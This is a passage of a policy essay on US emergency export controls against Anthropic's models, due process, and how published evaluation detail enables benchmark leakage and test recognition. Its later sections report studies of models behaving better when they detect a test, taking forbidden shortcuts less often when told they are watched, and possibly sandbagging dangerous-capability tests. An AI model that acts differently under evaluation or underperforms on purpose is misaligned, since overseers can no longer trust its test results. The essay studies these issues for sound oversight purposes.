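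Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, read Amazon's report after Anthropic gave it to her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. More than 100 other security specialists publicly objected to the order.

Anthropic also could not respond to reasons it had not been told. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that officials acted partly because they suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody in the White House had raised this with it. According to The Washington Post, the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency controls even before Fable's release. If either report is right, Anthropic could have disproved every claim about the jailbreak without addressing the government's main concern.

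### The center's part in the decision

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked which tests supported the order, who ran them, whether other models had faced the same standard, whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and what the company would have to do to get the order lifted. Jay Obernolte, one of the signatories, introduced his bill on the center the same day.

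Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs the department's export control bureau, answered some of this in July before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He testified that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that an "is informed" letter did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). License applications normally go to the State, Defense and Energy Departments. Kessler denied that a phone call had caused the order, saying that it was "based on our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether his bureau had made that evaluation, he said that the department's assessments were done elsewhere and named the US center.

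The center had some knowledge of the models. Anthropic says the US government helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. The center appears to have tested one of the models days before the shutdown, but to have had little influence on the decision. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards after the order and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

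That judgment is hard to reconcile with an order based on the center's evaluation. If the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, the center had probably not reported that they were failing. The testers may have changed their minds or warned about the model's underlying abilities rather than its safeguards, or Anthropic may have summarized their view generously. The center has published no assessment of either model, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. The official who signs an order should have to attach the testers' finding or state that there is none.

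The conditions for lifting the controls went well beyond fixing the flaw. Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also refuses more harmless requests. But according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Lutnick based his decision on the company's promises to report security risks and malicious activity and to work with the government on the release of current and future models. He reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke those promises. The promises may be sensible, but Anthropic made them while two of its main products were restricted, and it had no hearing at which to argue that repairing the flaw was enough.

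None of this shows that officials acted for partisan reasons. They also pressed OpenAI, which had much better relations with the administration, to limit its GPT-5.6 models at first to a small group of partners, though they did not order it to. An official told Axios that other models then on sale fell below the level of danger that Mythos had reached. That may be a fair distinction, but the department had not published any such level.

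### The "supply chain risk" designation

An earlier dispute made suspicion natural. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while the company wanted a contract that ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In late February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label no American company had received before. The formal notice followed in early March. The designation barred the military from using the company's models and contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

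Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the designation under one statute and Trump's instruction that all agencies stop using the company's products. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, which would violate the First Amendment. She also found that the government had probably denied Anthropic due process, because the company had received no notice or chance to respond.

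On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges accepted that the company would probably suffer some harm that money could not repair, but they gave more weight to the military's control over how it obtains AI during an armed conflict. Neither ruling was final, and the litigation was continuing in early July, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

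The two rulings show how much depends on the weight judges give the government's interest. A buyer needs some freedom to reject a supplier, so the Pentagon has a better claim to act without a hearing when it chooses its own software than the Commerce Department has when it cuts off a company's other customers. But the designation followed a disagreement over contract terms, which the Pentagon could have ended by buying from someone else, and did not rest on a test of what a model could do.

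The purchasing law behind the second designation normally requires an agency to tell a supplier what information it is relying on, as far as security allows, and give it 30 days to object. In an urgent case the agency can act first, but it must then give notice as soon as practicable, consider the reply and change its decision if appropriate. Congress has therefore already accepted, in a national security statute, that a company's hearing can come after the agency acts.

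After the June order, Hegseth connected the two disputes, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have expelled Anthropic, as Rozenshtein recounts. Sacks denied any connection (Nolan 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A company in this position cannot reasonably be expected to trust that denial, so it needs a reviewer from outside both departments.

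### Procedural rights under the EU AI Act

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about an EU-wide risk, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may, but need not, first open a "structured dialogue" in which the provider can offer commitments.

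The stronger rights come from an older EU law on product safety, which the AI Act extends to providers of these models. The authority must tell the company about a measure without delay, state the exact grounds for it and explain how to challenge it. Before it acts, it must give the company at least ten working days to be heard. If the matter is too urgent for that, it can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Before fining a provider, the Commission must also send it the preliminary findings and give it a hearing. The fine can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

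Ten working days from Friday, 12 June would have ended on 26 June. If the Commission did not consider the case urgent, a company in Anthropic's position could have kept selling its model for those two weeks while it prepared a reply. In an urgent case, the model might have gone offline as quickly as it did in the United States, but the company would have received the grounds in writing.

The European procedure has no independent reviewer at the first stage. The Commission investigates, hears the company and decides, so a company that distrusts it has to go to the EU's courts. The courts can suspend a measure while they consider a case, but a full judgment often takes years. The deadline for urgent cases is also vague, since "as soon as possible" could mean three days or two months.

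### When the danger cannot wait

Officials can object that they can't wait for a hearing when criminals may already be using a flaw. If a jailbreak really did let anyone take over a bank's network, leaving the model available during a week of argument could do far more harm than taking it offline for that week. Notice would also give the company time to lobby the president's friends.

American law has long accepted this objection as a reason to act before holding a hearing. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago condemn 47 barrels of poultry that inspectors considered rotten, without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. But the Court has also required the later hearing to be prompt. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness racing trainer for 15 days after his horse failed a drug test. The Court accepted the immediate suspension but found the procedure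 unconstitutional because a trainer could serve the whole penalty before getting a hearing. Anthropic's 18 days without a hearing raise the same problem.

An emergency order also works only on models that stay on a company's servers. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) point out in *The Next Mythos Moments* that once a company has published a model for anyone to download, the government may have no way to undo the release. For downloadable models, the notice and the hearing have to come before publication.

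Harsh emergency powers can make emergencies harder to detect. A developer that expects 90 minutes' notice and no hearing may hesitate to tell the government about a dangerous result. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The threat may persuade some of them to cooperate with voluntary testing, but it could also lead them to share as little as possible. Developers have more reason to be candid if they know they will get a hearing.

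### An emergency order that expires

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that the government produce a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a widely used model. The finding would go to the responsible committees of Congress within 48 hours, and the suspension would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. The export control bureau could act only on a written finding from the US center.

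These are good rules, but 30 days is too long. The June controls lasted 18 days, so they would have ended before the deadline. A rule that nobody may act without the center's finding could also backfire, because a president who wanted to protect a friendly company would only have to pressure the center's director. It would be safer to let the secretary act first and require the center to report within days, whatever it concludes.

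Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) would also require the government to show, for models that companies keep on their own servers, that the capability is not already available in foreign or freely downloadable systems. Otherwise a restriction could push users toward models that no American authority can monitor or switch off. The government should check this, but officials could not test every foreign model in one afternoon, and a model that makes a known attack much cheaper to carry out can still be dangerous. A second team should therefore do the check while the order is in force, in time for the hearing.

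Under the design proposed here, the commerce secretary signs a statement setting out the danger, the evidence, the reason for haste and why a narrower measure would not be enough. The statement covers narrower measures because an earlier order aimed at foreigners also shut out every American user. The secretary's order takes effect immediately and lasts 14 days. Three reviewers hold a hearing on the seventh day and report on the tenth. They are drawn by lot from a standing list of experts with no ties to the companies involved.

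The reviewers' report would not bind the secretary, because after *Trump v. Slaughter* a president could probably dismiss experts who had the power to lift an order. But the secretary could renew the order only once, for another 14 days, and would have to publish reasons for any disagreement with the reviewers. After 28 days the order would end unless a court extended it. The table applies these time limits to the June case.

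| Day | Date in 2026 | Under the proposed order | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Friday, 12 June | The order takes effect, with a signed statement of reasons | Lutnick sent a letter that gave no specific reasons, and Anthropic shut off both models |
| 1 | Saturday, 13 June | Anthropic receives the evidence | By Anthropic's account on the 12th, the government had given it only verbal evidence |
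| 2 | Sunday, 14 June | Congressional committees receive the statement | Four House members were still asking for the basis of the order on the 18th |
| 5 | Wednesday, 17 June | The center's second team reports and Anthropic replies | Technical talks had reached an impasse the day before |
| 7 | Friday, 19 June | The reviewers hold a hearing | No hearing |
| 10 | Monday, 22 June | The reviewers report in writing | No independent report |
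| 14 | Friday, 26 June | The order expires unless the secretary renews it in writing | Approved organizations regained Mythos 5, and Fable 5 stayed restricted |
| 18 | Tuesday, 30 June | Any renewed order is still in force, unless the secretary lifts it | Lutnick lifted the controls |
| 28 | Friday, 10 July | A renewed order ends unless a court extends it | Both models were already back |

The hearing would have fallen on Juneteenth, a federal holiday. The law should count calendar days anyway, because the model is offline on holidays too.

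Fable would still have disappeared on the first evening. If the reviewers had sided with Anthropic and Lutnick had accepted their report on 22 June, the controls would have ended eight days earlier. If the reviewers had found the danger real, he would probably have renewed the order, and the new filter might have ended it at about the same time as in reality. The time saved is modest, and the larger benefit is that Lutnick would have had to explain publicly on 26 June why Fable 5 should stay restricted. In reality, he could leave it restricted without giving a reason.

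A secretary could try to avoid the deadline by letting one order lapse and issuing another the next morning. The law should therefore require a court's permission for a second emergency order on the same model within 90 days, unless the new order concerns a different danger. The company and its customers should also be able to continue a lawsuit after an order ends. American courts usually dismiss a case once the dispute is over, but make an exception for disputes that are likely to recur and too short to litigate in time. An order limited to 28 days would often fit that exception, and the next secretary could learn from the ruling what the law allows.

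## How published test detail can weaken a test

A company that receives the full record of a failed test could train its next model on it. If the institution publishes the record, every developer can do the same, and people who intend harm can read it too. Officials who want to keep a report secret can therefore point to a real danger, whatever their motive. Their argument is easier to judge if they have to say which details would be dangerous to publish.

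People often treat three separate problems as one. A developer that knows a test may tune a model to it, a model may recognize a test and behave differently during it, and an outsider may learn from a report how to cause harm. The table shows which details contribute to each problem.

| Detail | Tuning by the developer | Recognition by the model | Harm by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Matters most | Matters if they reach the training data | Matters only if an answer is dangerous in itself |
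| Scoring | Matters if it is precise enough to train against | Matters if the model learns what graders reward | Rarely matters |
| Test environment | Matters if a developer can copy it | Matters most | Matters if it copies a real system |
| Threshold | Matters little while the questions stay secret | Rarely matters | Rarely matters |
| Method | A general description matters little | Matters if descriptions reach the training data | Matters most if it includes the steps that got past safeguards |

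### Tuning and leakage

Tuning can happen by accident. Companies train models on huge amounts of text and code from the internet, so a published test question can end up in the training data. Researchers call this leakage or contamination.

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model reads the description of a bug and writes a fix, which must pass tests the model cannot see. OpenAI released the set in 2024, and the industry used it to compare models. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 and explained its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

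To look for leakage, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns on each problem. All three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or the exact wording of the description for at least some problems. GPT-5 could see the answers while it questioned them, but OpenAI checked the strongest cases to make sure it had not revealed them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. For one, the hidden tests required a setting that the description never mentioned, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's later history.

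The audit found leakage in every model OpenAI examined but did not measure how many points it added. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a controlled experiment that gives some idea of the effect. Researchers trained a small model on 15,000 ordinary examples, and it averaged 42.5 percent on six benchmarks. When they trained the same model on slightly fewer examples that included three complete copies of the benchmarks, it averaged 53.3 percent. With 1.2 million ordinary examples and no leakage, it averaged 61.2 percent. Leakage therefore produced more than half the gain of real improvement with far less training data, though a developer would rarely leak three full copies by accident.

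Some public tests show no sign of the problem. *GIM* (2026) compared 47 model configurations on public and private versions of a reasoning test. The two sets of results correlated at about 0.97, and no model did conspicuously better on the public version. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, has 30 public and 112 held-out questions. The 28 models tested averaged 68.3 percent on the public questions and 72.0 percent on the held-out ones. Leakage would produce the opposite pattern, although the paper cautions that this comparison is not a test for contamination. Both benchmarks were new, so developers had probably had little chance to train on them, whereas the SWE-bench problems had been on the internet for years.

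A model with web access can also find an answer during the test. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), which cites the US center on this point, treats this as a separate form of leakage that most surveys leave out. Such leakage doesn't always change the score much. Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions by Claude Opus 4.6 in one web research test. When it blocked the leaked pages and reran those problems, the model still solved eight, and its overall score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent.

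A developer who wants to exploit a test mainly needs the questions, the reference answers or a very precise scoring guide. The pass threshold is much less useful, because knowing that it is 50 percent does not help a model answer the questions.

A developer may want a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that a model could deliberately underperform on such a test, either on its own or because people instructed it to. A published threshold would show how far the score has to fall. Elected officials should still publish the threshold, but the risk of deliberate underperformance makes it more important to keep the questions secret.

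### Comparing public and held-out scores

An institution can look for leakage by giving a model two sets of tasks, one public and one held out. Suppose the model solves 80 percent of 200 public tasks and 60 percent of 200 held-out tasks of equal difficulty. For scores *p*₁ and *p*₂ on *n*₁ and *n*₂ tasks, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by luck, is

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂) = √(0.8 × 0.2/200 + 0.6 × 0.4/200) ≈ 0.045

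The standard error of the gap is about 4.5 percentage points, so the 20-point gap is about 4.5 standard errors. If the model were equally good at both sets, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 comparisons. The testers can fairly conclude that something about the public tasks helped the model, and leakage is the obvious candidate.

The conclusion holds only if the two sets are equally difficult. A model that has never seen any of the tasks might solve 90 percent of the easy ones and 50 percent of the hard ones. It would then score 80 percent on a public set with 150 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, and 60 percent on a held-out set with 50 easy tasks and 150 hard ones. The gap is the same as before, but there is no leakage. Someone who wanted to accuse a company of cheating could produce this result by putting more of the hard tasks in the held-out set.

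The best protection is to write all 400 tasks first and then assign them to the two sets at random. The testers can also compare the sets' easy tasks and hard tasks separately. This is also useful if, as *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues, a leaked test retains most of its useful information in the few hard tasks that models have not seen.

If the sets already exist, an older model can help check whether they are equally difficult. Suppose a model trained before the tasks were public scores 55 percent on the public set and 50 percent on the held-out set. Leakage cannot explain this five-point gap, so a difference in difficulty probably accounts for about five points of the newer model's 20-point gap as well. The remaining 15 points have a standard error of about 6.7, because the older model's scores are uncertain too. A gap of only 2.2 standard errors justifies further testing but not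 an accusation.

Small leaks are hard to detect. With 200 tasks in each set, two standard errors is a gap of about nine points, and halving that takes four times as many tasks. Testers who check many models will also get false alarms. If they check 12 models and none has seen the problems, there is still about a 46 percent chance that at least one will cross the usual 5 percent significance threshold. *MathConstruct* (2025) compared 12 models on original and reworded mathematics problems. One model did 4.0 points better on the originals, with a margin of error of 3.6. That would be significant for a single model, but not after correcting for the 12 comparisons.

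The comparison cannot reveal whether an official has passed the held-out tasks to a favored company, because the company's model would then do equally well on both sets. Ordinary testing also makes a held-out set less reliable, because testers must send the questions to the developer's servers if the model runs there. An institution should therefore keep some tasks in reserve, known to only a few testers, and use them when a result looks suspicious.

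### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a clear example of a product built to recognize a published test. American regulators tested emissions by running cars on rollers in a laboratory under a fixed, public procedure. According to the government's notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the company's software checked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. These inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure".

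Volkswagen's software turned a car's pollution controls fully on when it detected an emissions test. In normal driving it made them less effective, and the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* reports that roughly 482,000 cars sold in the United States may have had the software. The EPA's own laboratory checks had not detected it.

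Researchers at West Virginia University caught Volkswagen's cheating without setting out to. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, had commissioned them to measure the emissions of three European diesels, a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW. They fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens polluted far more there than on laboratory rollers, while the BMW generally did not. The California regulator, CARB, says in *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* that this work prompted its own investigation and the EPA's. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after both agencies had demanded an explanation.

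Knowing the exact, unvarying test procedure helped Volkswagen design software to cheat on it. The emissions limit was also public, which helped researchers see at once that the cars were exceeding it. A week after accusing the company, the Environmental Protection Agency told manufacturers that it might require additional tests to look for such software.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a small AI counterpart to Volkswagen's software, a model that researchers deliberately trained to add a certain kind of note to its computer code during tests and leave it out in real use. The difference shrank when they adjusted the model's internal activity to resemble real use, which testers can do only with access to the model's inner workings. Unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers wrote on purpose, an AI model can learn to recognize tests without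 anyone planning it.

### How often models recognize tests

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported with OpenAI in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during one experimental training run. A single run cannot establish how fast awareness grows in general, but newer work also suggests that it is increasing.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use. Two of the researchers work at UK AISI. Given one test record and one real record, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76 percent of the time and the best model 89 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Within each company's line, the newest model did best. The researchers asked the models directly whether the records came from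 tests, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to a normal rate.

Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

The system cards that developers publish for new models now report signs that a model recognizes tests. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that its Sonnet 5 model remarked on being in a test significantly more often than earlier models had. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, the company examined the model's internals as well as its words. In 43 percent of audit records, it found signs that the model took the situation for a test and that this affected a real choice, compared with 32, 35 and 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*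 (cheema, 2026) objects that the system card gives almost no estimate of how the model's behavior changed, or in which direction. This gap is serious because an institution needs to know whether a test makes a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

### Whether recognition changes behavior

Several studies have found that models behave better when they think they are being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) note in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI found that a model took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when it reasoned about being in a test. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6, it saw modest increases in some kinds of bad behavior, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, according to a passage that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic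 added that suspecting a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would be just as careful with real criminals.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a much larger change in an experiment that gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut. In some runs, the instructions began with a sentence saying the task was part of a test of behavior. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs without the sentence and 7 percent with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rates were 57 and 53 percent. The author calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and these figures come from one task.

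Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. In November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the models' behavior in similar situations in anonymized records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that every model did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models said they were in a test in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of the test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real ones.

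Hsu and Arnesen think that whether a model respected the warnings depended on its guess about the purpose of the test. Models that guessed correctly respected the warnings 61.3 percent of the time. Models that mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material did so only 22.8 percent of the time, perhaps because they treated the warning itself as a trick. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and six models are a small sample.

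Other researchers have found little effect. Heidari and colleagues cite an experiment by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being in a test barely changed its answers. The results probably differ because the models, the tests and the ways of measuring awareness all differ, so an institution has to measure the effect for each model and each kind of test rather than apply a standard correction to its scores.

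Details of the environment best help a model recognize a test, because it can learn to spot a fictional company or an odd set of files that appears in every test. General descriptions of test design may matter too. In a study described by Heidari and colleagues, Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on invented documents about how evaluations work. The models then scored as safer, even though they never mentioned being in a test. This is the best available argument for caution about publishing methods. But the researchers deliberately trained the models on these documents, and a few official reports among billions of web pages would probably have a weaker effect.

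When a model recognizes that it is being tested, officials also gain a new excuse to dismiss the results. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a formal assessment of a model because the model remarked on the test so often that the results were unreliable. The evaluator's decision was honest, but an official could use the same reasoning to set aside an unwelcome finding about an ally's model. The test plan should therefore state in advance how much recognition would invalidate a result, and the institution should report the recognition rate for every company.

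### When a report helps an attacker

The most dangerous part of a report is usually the working method, such as the wording that got past a model's safeguards, the tools and guidance that made the model effective, or the model's answer to a question about a pathogen. Readers rarely need any of this to understand the finding. UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview took over a simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts, which warns defenders without showing criminals how to repeat the attack. Anthropic was also able to tell the public in June 2026, without describing the technique, that someone had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards.

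Even a score published without further detail gives attackers some help, because they can use it to choose a model. The help is small if the developer already advertises the model's abilities, as most do, but it could be larger if testers discover an unexpected ability, especially in a model that anyone can download. A report on a test in an invented office network reveals little that attackers can use, but a report on a test in an accurate copy of a real power station's controls could serve as a plan for an attack.

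Researchers have measured leakage and recognition many times, but hardly anyone seems to have measured how much attackers learn from official test reports. Officials and critics who disagree about whether a paragraph is dangerous therefore can't cite much evidence, but they can still argue about what a reader could do only with that paragraph. An official who can't name anything has a weak case for withholding it.

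### What secrecy cannot fix

Keeping a test secret protects well against tuning a model to it, but does little to stop the model from recognizing that the situation is artificial, which it can do without having seen the questions. According to Infobae, OpenAI says stronger models more easily spot invented data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem deliberately placed. A test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may therefore look fake to the next. Some models have detected simulations based on real conversations, because the simulated parts did not quite fit.

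Testers also cannot rely on a model's answers to show when it has identified a possible test. Heidari and colleagues could distinguish test questions from ordinary ones, though far from perfectly, using the internal activity of each of six downloadable models. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers gave no sign that it had identified a possible test. The two kinds of questions also differed in topic and style, which may have made them easier to tell apart, although the researchers designed their measure to limit this. More realistic tests should help, as would comparing test results with records of real use. Companies hold those records, so a body that depends on voluntary access would have to ask for them.

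Secrecy also hides mistakes. Three engineers checked each of the 1,699 problems from which OpenAI selected the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. In the 2026 audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had often failed. The company judged 59.4 percent of them seriously flawed, which is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the full set. Many rejected correct answers for lacking details that the problem description had left out. The industry had used these flawed problems for a year and a half, even though anyone could read them.

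OpenAI then recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but later had to withdraw the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the test's tasks are broken. Its automated review, with a researcher making the final judgment, identified 200 bad tasks among the 731 public ones, and outside engineers identified 249. The best model had solved 80.3 percent of the 731 and failed only about 144, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks in the lower count. Some of the hidden tests were too weak to catch an incomplete answer, so the flaws could raise a score as well as lower it.

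In a secret government test, similar flaws could decide whether a company may sell its product, and neither the company nor the public could detect them or a convenient change to the test. AusClinBench raised the accuracy it required of a model to 95 percent after results had been seen, and readers can judge that decision because the paper gives the date and the reason. The public can't check a secret test this way, so an expert from outside the government should inspect the questions and scoring of every secret test, even when no company disputes the finding.

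## Deciding what to publish, delay or withhold

An official who keeps a whole report secret because of one dangerous page also hides anything in it that embarrasses the government. Deciding item by item what to withhold prevents this. U.S. federal agencies already have a similar duty under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request government records. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado has explained that an agency that withholds part of a record must still release "any reasonably segregable portion" of the rest.

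### Four groups

The institution can sort everything an evaluation produces into four groups. It publishes most items within five working days of adopting the finding, publishes some after a longer delay, shows others only to reviewers with security clearances, and withholds a few permanently.

Whoever sorts an item should ask what it would let readers do that they can't do already. If the answer is nothing, and publication would not spoil a test still in use, the institution should publish it immediately. If publication would cause harm only until a known event, such as a software repair, the institution should delay it until then. Test questions still in use and anything that would expose an intelligence source should go to cleared reviewers. The institution should keep an item secret permanently only if it will stay dangerous and nobody needs it in order to judge the finding, as with working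 attack code.

The testers propose a group for each item, because they know what it contains. A publication officer, a career employee outside the testing team, makes the decision. A security agency can object in writing within the five days, in which case the institution's head decides. A minister can overrule the head only to delay an item, and that order lapses after 30 days unless the minister signs another with a new reason. Ministers should not be able to order publication, because a government could then release the one detail that hurts a company it disfavors.

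Each decision needs a written record with a neutral description of the item, the harm expected from publication, the name of the person who decided and an end date. "National security" is too vague to count as a reason, because a reviewer cannot check it. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information similarly requires officials to set a date or event for declassification, and forbids them to classify anything to "prevent embarrassment to a person, organization, or agency".

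A delay should last at most 90 days, a limit that already works in computer security. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, generally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. In July 2025 it also began announcing, about a week after reporting a flaw, the affected product and the date the 90 days end. Customers then know that a report exists and when to expect it, while attackers learn little.

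The publication officer reviews items held for cleared reviewers every year and permanently withheld items every five years, since attack code becomes harmless once nobody uses the software it targets. If nobody renews a delay before it expires, the institution publishes the item. Representative Gottheimer's bill on mandatory reviews would similarly let a company deploy a model if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk. But a missed review should not automatically release attack code, so for the two most secret groups the institution should publish a list of overdue reviews instead.

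### One cyber evaluation, item by item

Suppose the institution tests Harrier 3, a fictional model that Northgate already sells. The model takes over a simulated hospital network in 7 of 20 attempts, or 35 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 18 to 57 percent. The threshold, published in advance, is 25 percent, so the model has crossed it. In one attempt, the model also finds a previously unknown flaw in a real file transfer program. The institution adopts its finding on 1 March 2027.

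| Item | Group | Recorded reason | When the decision ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The existence and date of the finding, and the model's name and version | At once | None needed | Does not apply |
| The result, the threshold and the number of attempts | At once | None needed | Does not apply |
| A tester's signed dissent, which argues that 20 attempts are too few | At once | None needed | Does not apply |
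| Northgate's reply | At once | None needed | Does not apply |
| The flaw in the file transfer program | After a delay | Criminals could use it before a repair exists | When the maker releases a repair, and by 30 May 2027 at the latest |
| The general kind of trick that got past Harrier's safeguards | After a delay | The trick still works | When Northgate blocks it, and by 30 May 2027 at the latest |
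| The exact wording of the trick | Cleared reviewers | It may work on other companies' models | Review by 1 March 2028 |
| The simulated network, the scoring program and the full record of each attempt | Cleared reviewers | The institution will use the test again | When the institution retires the test, with a review by 1 March 2028 |
| An intelligence report about a foreign group that attacks hospitals | Cleared reviewers | It would expose a source | Review by 1 March 2028 |
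| Working attack code for the flaw | Never | Some hospitals will install the repair late or not at all | Review by 1 March 2032 |
| A real hospital's network plan, which the testers used as a model | Never | It would help someone attack that hospital | Review by 1 March 2032 |

Northgate might ask for time to improve the safeguards before the institution publishes the result. The institution should refuse, because nobody could learn how to repeat the attack from the number 7, and hospitals that use Harrier need the warning now. The dissent will probably embarrass the institution, but that is no reason to delay publishing it.

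The flaw in the file transfer program is harder to decide about, because an intelligence agency may want to keep it secret for use in its own operations. The US government has had a published procedure for such choices since 2017. Agencies weigh a flaw's value for spying against the danger to everyone who uses the software, and each year they reconsider any flaw they keep secret. If they kept this one secret, the institution would have to withhold its description of the flaw for longer, but it could still publish everything about Harrier's score.

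Items that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Before publication, someone who did not write the report should read the whole public version as an attacker would and try to infer what was withheld.

### Executive Order 14409 and the case for secrecy

The US government chose much broader secrecy when it set up its own review of advanced models. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It orders agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. That phrase may refer only to setting the threshold, but commentators generally read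 it as also covering the decision to designate each model.

The order's voluntary framework offers the government up to 30 days of early access to a model. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Developers can ask whether a model under development is covered, and they and the government together choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next.

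Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require anyone to tell the public how many models the government has examined, which ones crossed the threshold or when. No such duty existed before the order. The Congressional Research Service points out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency.

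Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, states the main argument for keeping the benchmark secret before replying to it. If adversaries such as hostile states could read the benchmark, they could work out which attacks the government would miss and concentrate on those. Developers could also tune a model to stay below the threshold.

She replies with objections about due process and accountability. Participating companies will presumably learn their own scores, but smaller companies, researchers and journalists cannot know where the threshold is, how officials chose it or whether they apply it consistently. A company that cannot see the standard will struggle to contest a decision based on it. She notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to Congress's auditor. In drug approval and vehicle safety,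 by contrast, she points out that regulators publish criteria and keep records that courts can examine. She also takes the reported halt in the US center's publications as a sign that the secrecy would spread.

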